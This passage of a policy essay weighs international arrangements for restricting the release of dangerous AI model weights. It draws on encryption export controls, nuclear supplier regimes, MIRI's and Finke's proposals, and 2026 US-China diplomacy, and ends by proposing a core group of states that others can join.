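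In January 2000 the United States let companies export most consumer encryption of any strength to all but a few embargoed countries after a single review. It also allowed people to publish source code online if they notified the government. Foreign competition, pressure from industry and Congress, and the growth of online shopping all contributed to these changes. So did the risk of losing in court, after an appeals panel had ruled against the licensing system in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

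The controls did keep many people abroad on browsers with weak encryption for years when they might have had strong encryption. They also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

### Do weights resemble software or uranium?

Once someone publishes a model's weights, copies spread as they did with the encryption software PGP, and a single release supplies every future user. The nuclear suppliers failed to keep the bomb from Pakistan but could still make it harder for the next country to get. An arrangement on AI can't similarly restrict access to a model that is already public.

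Making a model's weights is more like enriching uranium than writing encryption software. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program alone in 1991, because mathematicians had already published the methods. Nobody could write the weights of Kimi K3 alone, because they come from a training run on thousands of specialised chips. The census of developer states found only two or three near the frontier, compared with the 35 countries in Hoffman's count.

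Model weights are harder to guard than uranium. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so inspectors cannot detect the theft by looking for missing material, as they can when they weigh uranium. The comparison also gets weaker every year as training gets cheaper. The record of supplier groups is therefore a better guide to the first months after a capability appears, while the history of encryption is a better guide to the period after that.

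A licence to publish model weights also has to work differently from an ordinary export licence. Officials in a supplier group can approve the sale of an item to a Canadian hospital and refuse the sale of the same item to a weapons laboratory. When a company publishes weights, officials have no named buyer to check, so they can judge only the model.

### What would more members add?

States with no developers may still host websites that store models. If a restricted model leaked, members of a broader agreement could order hosts on their territory to remove the weights and stop distributing modified versions. Removal mainly deters casual users, but fewer reliable hosts remain as more countries accept this duty.

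Wider membership would also leave fewer places for researchers to move to. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that even a handful of frontier researchers could make a large difference in a country outside an agreement if they moved there. For a release restriction, the most worrying case is a team that leaves with unpublished weights or the experience to reproduce them. Such a team would have less reason to move to a country that has promised not to let it publish them, even if that country has never trained a large model.

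Universal agreements also have more legitimacy, because governments that helped write a rule have less reason to see it as the work of a cartel and more reason to enforce it. Many countries without nuclear industries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. A group of suppliers could have offered the same access, but the treaty gave every member a claim to it.

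Broad agreements take much longer to conclude than agreements among a few suppliers. The nuclear suppliers published common rules about three years after their first meeting. Serious negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in the 1980s, and the treaty took effect in 1997. Even three years would be too long for a capability that Chinese developers might reproduce in four to seven months, so even a small group would have to agree on its rule before the dangerous model existed.

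Adding members can also make restrictions harder to adopt when every member must consent. Suppose each member independently has a 5% chance of vetoing a proposal to restrict a particular model. The chance of a veto would be 14% with three members and 83% with 35, the present size of the missile regime. A larger group could vote by majority instead, but then the United States or China could be bound by a decision it had opposed, and both would probably refuse to join on those terms.

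Under Barrett's weakest-link argument, only the states that could release the model have to commit at the start. Other states can join later with lighter duties, without delaying the first agreement.

### MIRI's plan to start with two powers

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting frontier training and research, possibly for decades, which goes much further than restricting release. MIRI fears that people could lose control of a far more capable system wherever it is built, so it thinks a halt must eventually cover every country.

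Even so, the plan would start with an executive council of only the United States and China, and others with significant power might join later. MIRI wants few governments to have a say over changes, so that the council can act quickly. The draft on the book's website instead gives five seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to members elected from different regions, and most decisions need only a majority. More countries would have a say, but they could outvote both the United States and China.

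The MIRI team also gives practical reasons for seeking broad participation. Members have to watch every country that stays out, which is expensive while the group is small. Companies in those countries can undercut companies that obey the rules, which will then lobby their governments to leave the agreement. Members might also secretly move forbidden work to an outside country, and outsiders could keep improving chips and training methods until a small, hidden set of chips was enough to do that work.

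Some of these reasons apply less to a release restriction, because releases are public and members would spend less on monitoring outsiders. The concerns about researchers and about companies that undercut the rules still apply fully.

Members would offer time on their computing clusters to countries that join, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not buy advanced chips, and members might ban imports of their AI services. MIRI expects this to work because few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. To have this leverage, an arrangement would need to include Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as the states whose companies train the models.

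The plan also includes "do-not-assist" duties, which would bar citizens and companies of member states from funding, teaching or equipping banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved abroad to do such research would risk arrest. A release restriction would need only a narrower duty that forbids people from taking unpublished weights abroad or helping someone else publish them.

If sanctions failed, members could sabotage or seize an outsider's hardware. The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments can resist a country seeking forbidden technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, so its case is weak support for the approach. Attacking another country's data centres also risks war, which is hard to justify for a few months' delay in the release of a hacking model.

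### NATO, China and the way out

Finke asks how an agreement to limit AI should end, a question most proposals neglect. In his scenario, China and NATO members cap the computation used for training, while some weaker developers stay outside. He recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely continue. He would also let a member withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances.

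A member would have to give four months' notice before withdrawing. Finke chose that period to match the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre, so that members could resume large training runs before an outsider with enough chips had built one. Four months is shorter than usual, as only 28% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements were four months or less.

A release restriction would need different withdrawal terms. A country leaving Finke's agreement still has to train its next model, but a country leaving a release restriction may already have several dangerous models that it could publish the day its notice expired. The rule should therefore keep applying to any model that members restricted before the withdrawal, at least until defenders have had the time they were promised. A government might still publish those models early, but it would have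 to break its promise openly.

Finke assumes that members cannot switch off one another's data centres and will comply mainly to protect their reputations. This is probably realistic for an agreement between the United States and China. It also makes his scenario less reassuring, because a member may care little about its reputation once an outsider is about to catch up.

### Has any forum discussed releases?

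The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power to act. All 193 member states took part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other participants put safety first. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not authorised any after that. A 40-member scientific panel supplies evidence to the Dialogue but deliberately makes no policy recommendations. The four themes in Geneva included safe and trustworthy AI, but none was specifically about publishing model weights.

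China's new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is more concerned with spreading models than with restricting them. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that no Western countries and few African ones signed, and that the organisation has made no clear commitments. Homeland Security Newswire observes that an institution able to spread open-weight models could also ration them. If China agreed to hold back a dangerous model, WAICO might be a useful place to offer its partners safer versions. For now, however, Xi is promising more openness. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies at its summit in New Delhi.

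The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which tries to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories by the end of June, including the Netherlands. After the June order against Anthropic, many signatories want assurances that they will keep their access to American frontier models. Such assurances could become part of a bargain over releases.

The talks between the United States and China matter most. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that in earlier talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two countries did agree later that year to keep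 AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The talks came closest to addressing model releases in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed both governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Taken literally, that aim requires some control over publication, but Bessent did not say so and may have been thinking of theft.

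China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September. Days later, Trump and Xi announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical descriptions from the two governments. Both mention "risks and benefits" and incidents, but not model releases. Consultant Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

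On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help the two governments restrict releases, because a restriction needs tests that both accept. But he spoke only of comparing methods, and neither side promised to hold back a model that failed.

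Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no agreement on model releases. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On the same day, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". His opposition rules out a universal treaty for now, but it may leave room for a narrow bargain between two governments, which he could present as his own deal. Trump and Xi planned to meet again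 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### A small core that others can join

The most promising design combines the two approaches. The United States and China would accept a binding rule against publishing any model that fails agreed tests for particular dangers. They would implement the rule through national licences, as supplier groups do. France would join them, through the EU if necessary, before Mistral had a model that failed the tests. Other states could join at any time, with lighter duties, and would get access to the restricted models in return.

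The core states could begin by giving each other advance notice of large open-weight releases. They could send it through the new incident channel, much as states that subscribe to the Hague Code announce missile launches beforehand. China's draft export controls would already give its government the information, since companies would have to report what they publish. The United States would need to create a new reporting duty for American developers. Notice alone would not stop a release, but each government would have a chance to object and would learn whether the other's warnings were reliable.

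A state without developers would promise to pass the same release law, order local hosts to remove any restricted model that leaked, and bar newcomers from publishing weights they had brought with them. These promises would be a small burden. In return, its hospitals, banks and security agencies could use the restricted models as a service, and its researchers could have time on members' computers. Members would need to deny some of these benefits to states that stayed out, or no state would gain by joining. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention has barred its parties since 2000 from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it.

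The core could offer both American and Chinese models to countries that join, so that neither government alone could cut them off completely. This would make its promise of access more credible than one from the United States alone. American officials would dislike giving up some control, but without a credible promise they have little to offer a country that can download Chinese models for free.

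The members would also have to decide who belongs in the core. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only the five states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers. India has long called this discriminatory and has never signed. A core limited to today's leaders would provoke similar resentment, and it would become obsolete as other countries caught up. Members could instead admit any state whose developer came within, say, 12 months of the frontier. That rule would bring in states before their developers had the most dangerous models, but it would also reward countries for building advanced models. Members could weaken that incentive by giving a few elected seats to states without developers, as long as those states could not veto an urgent restriction.
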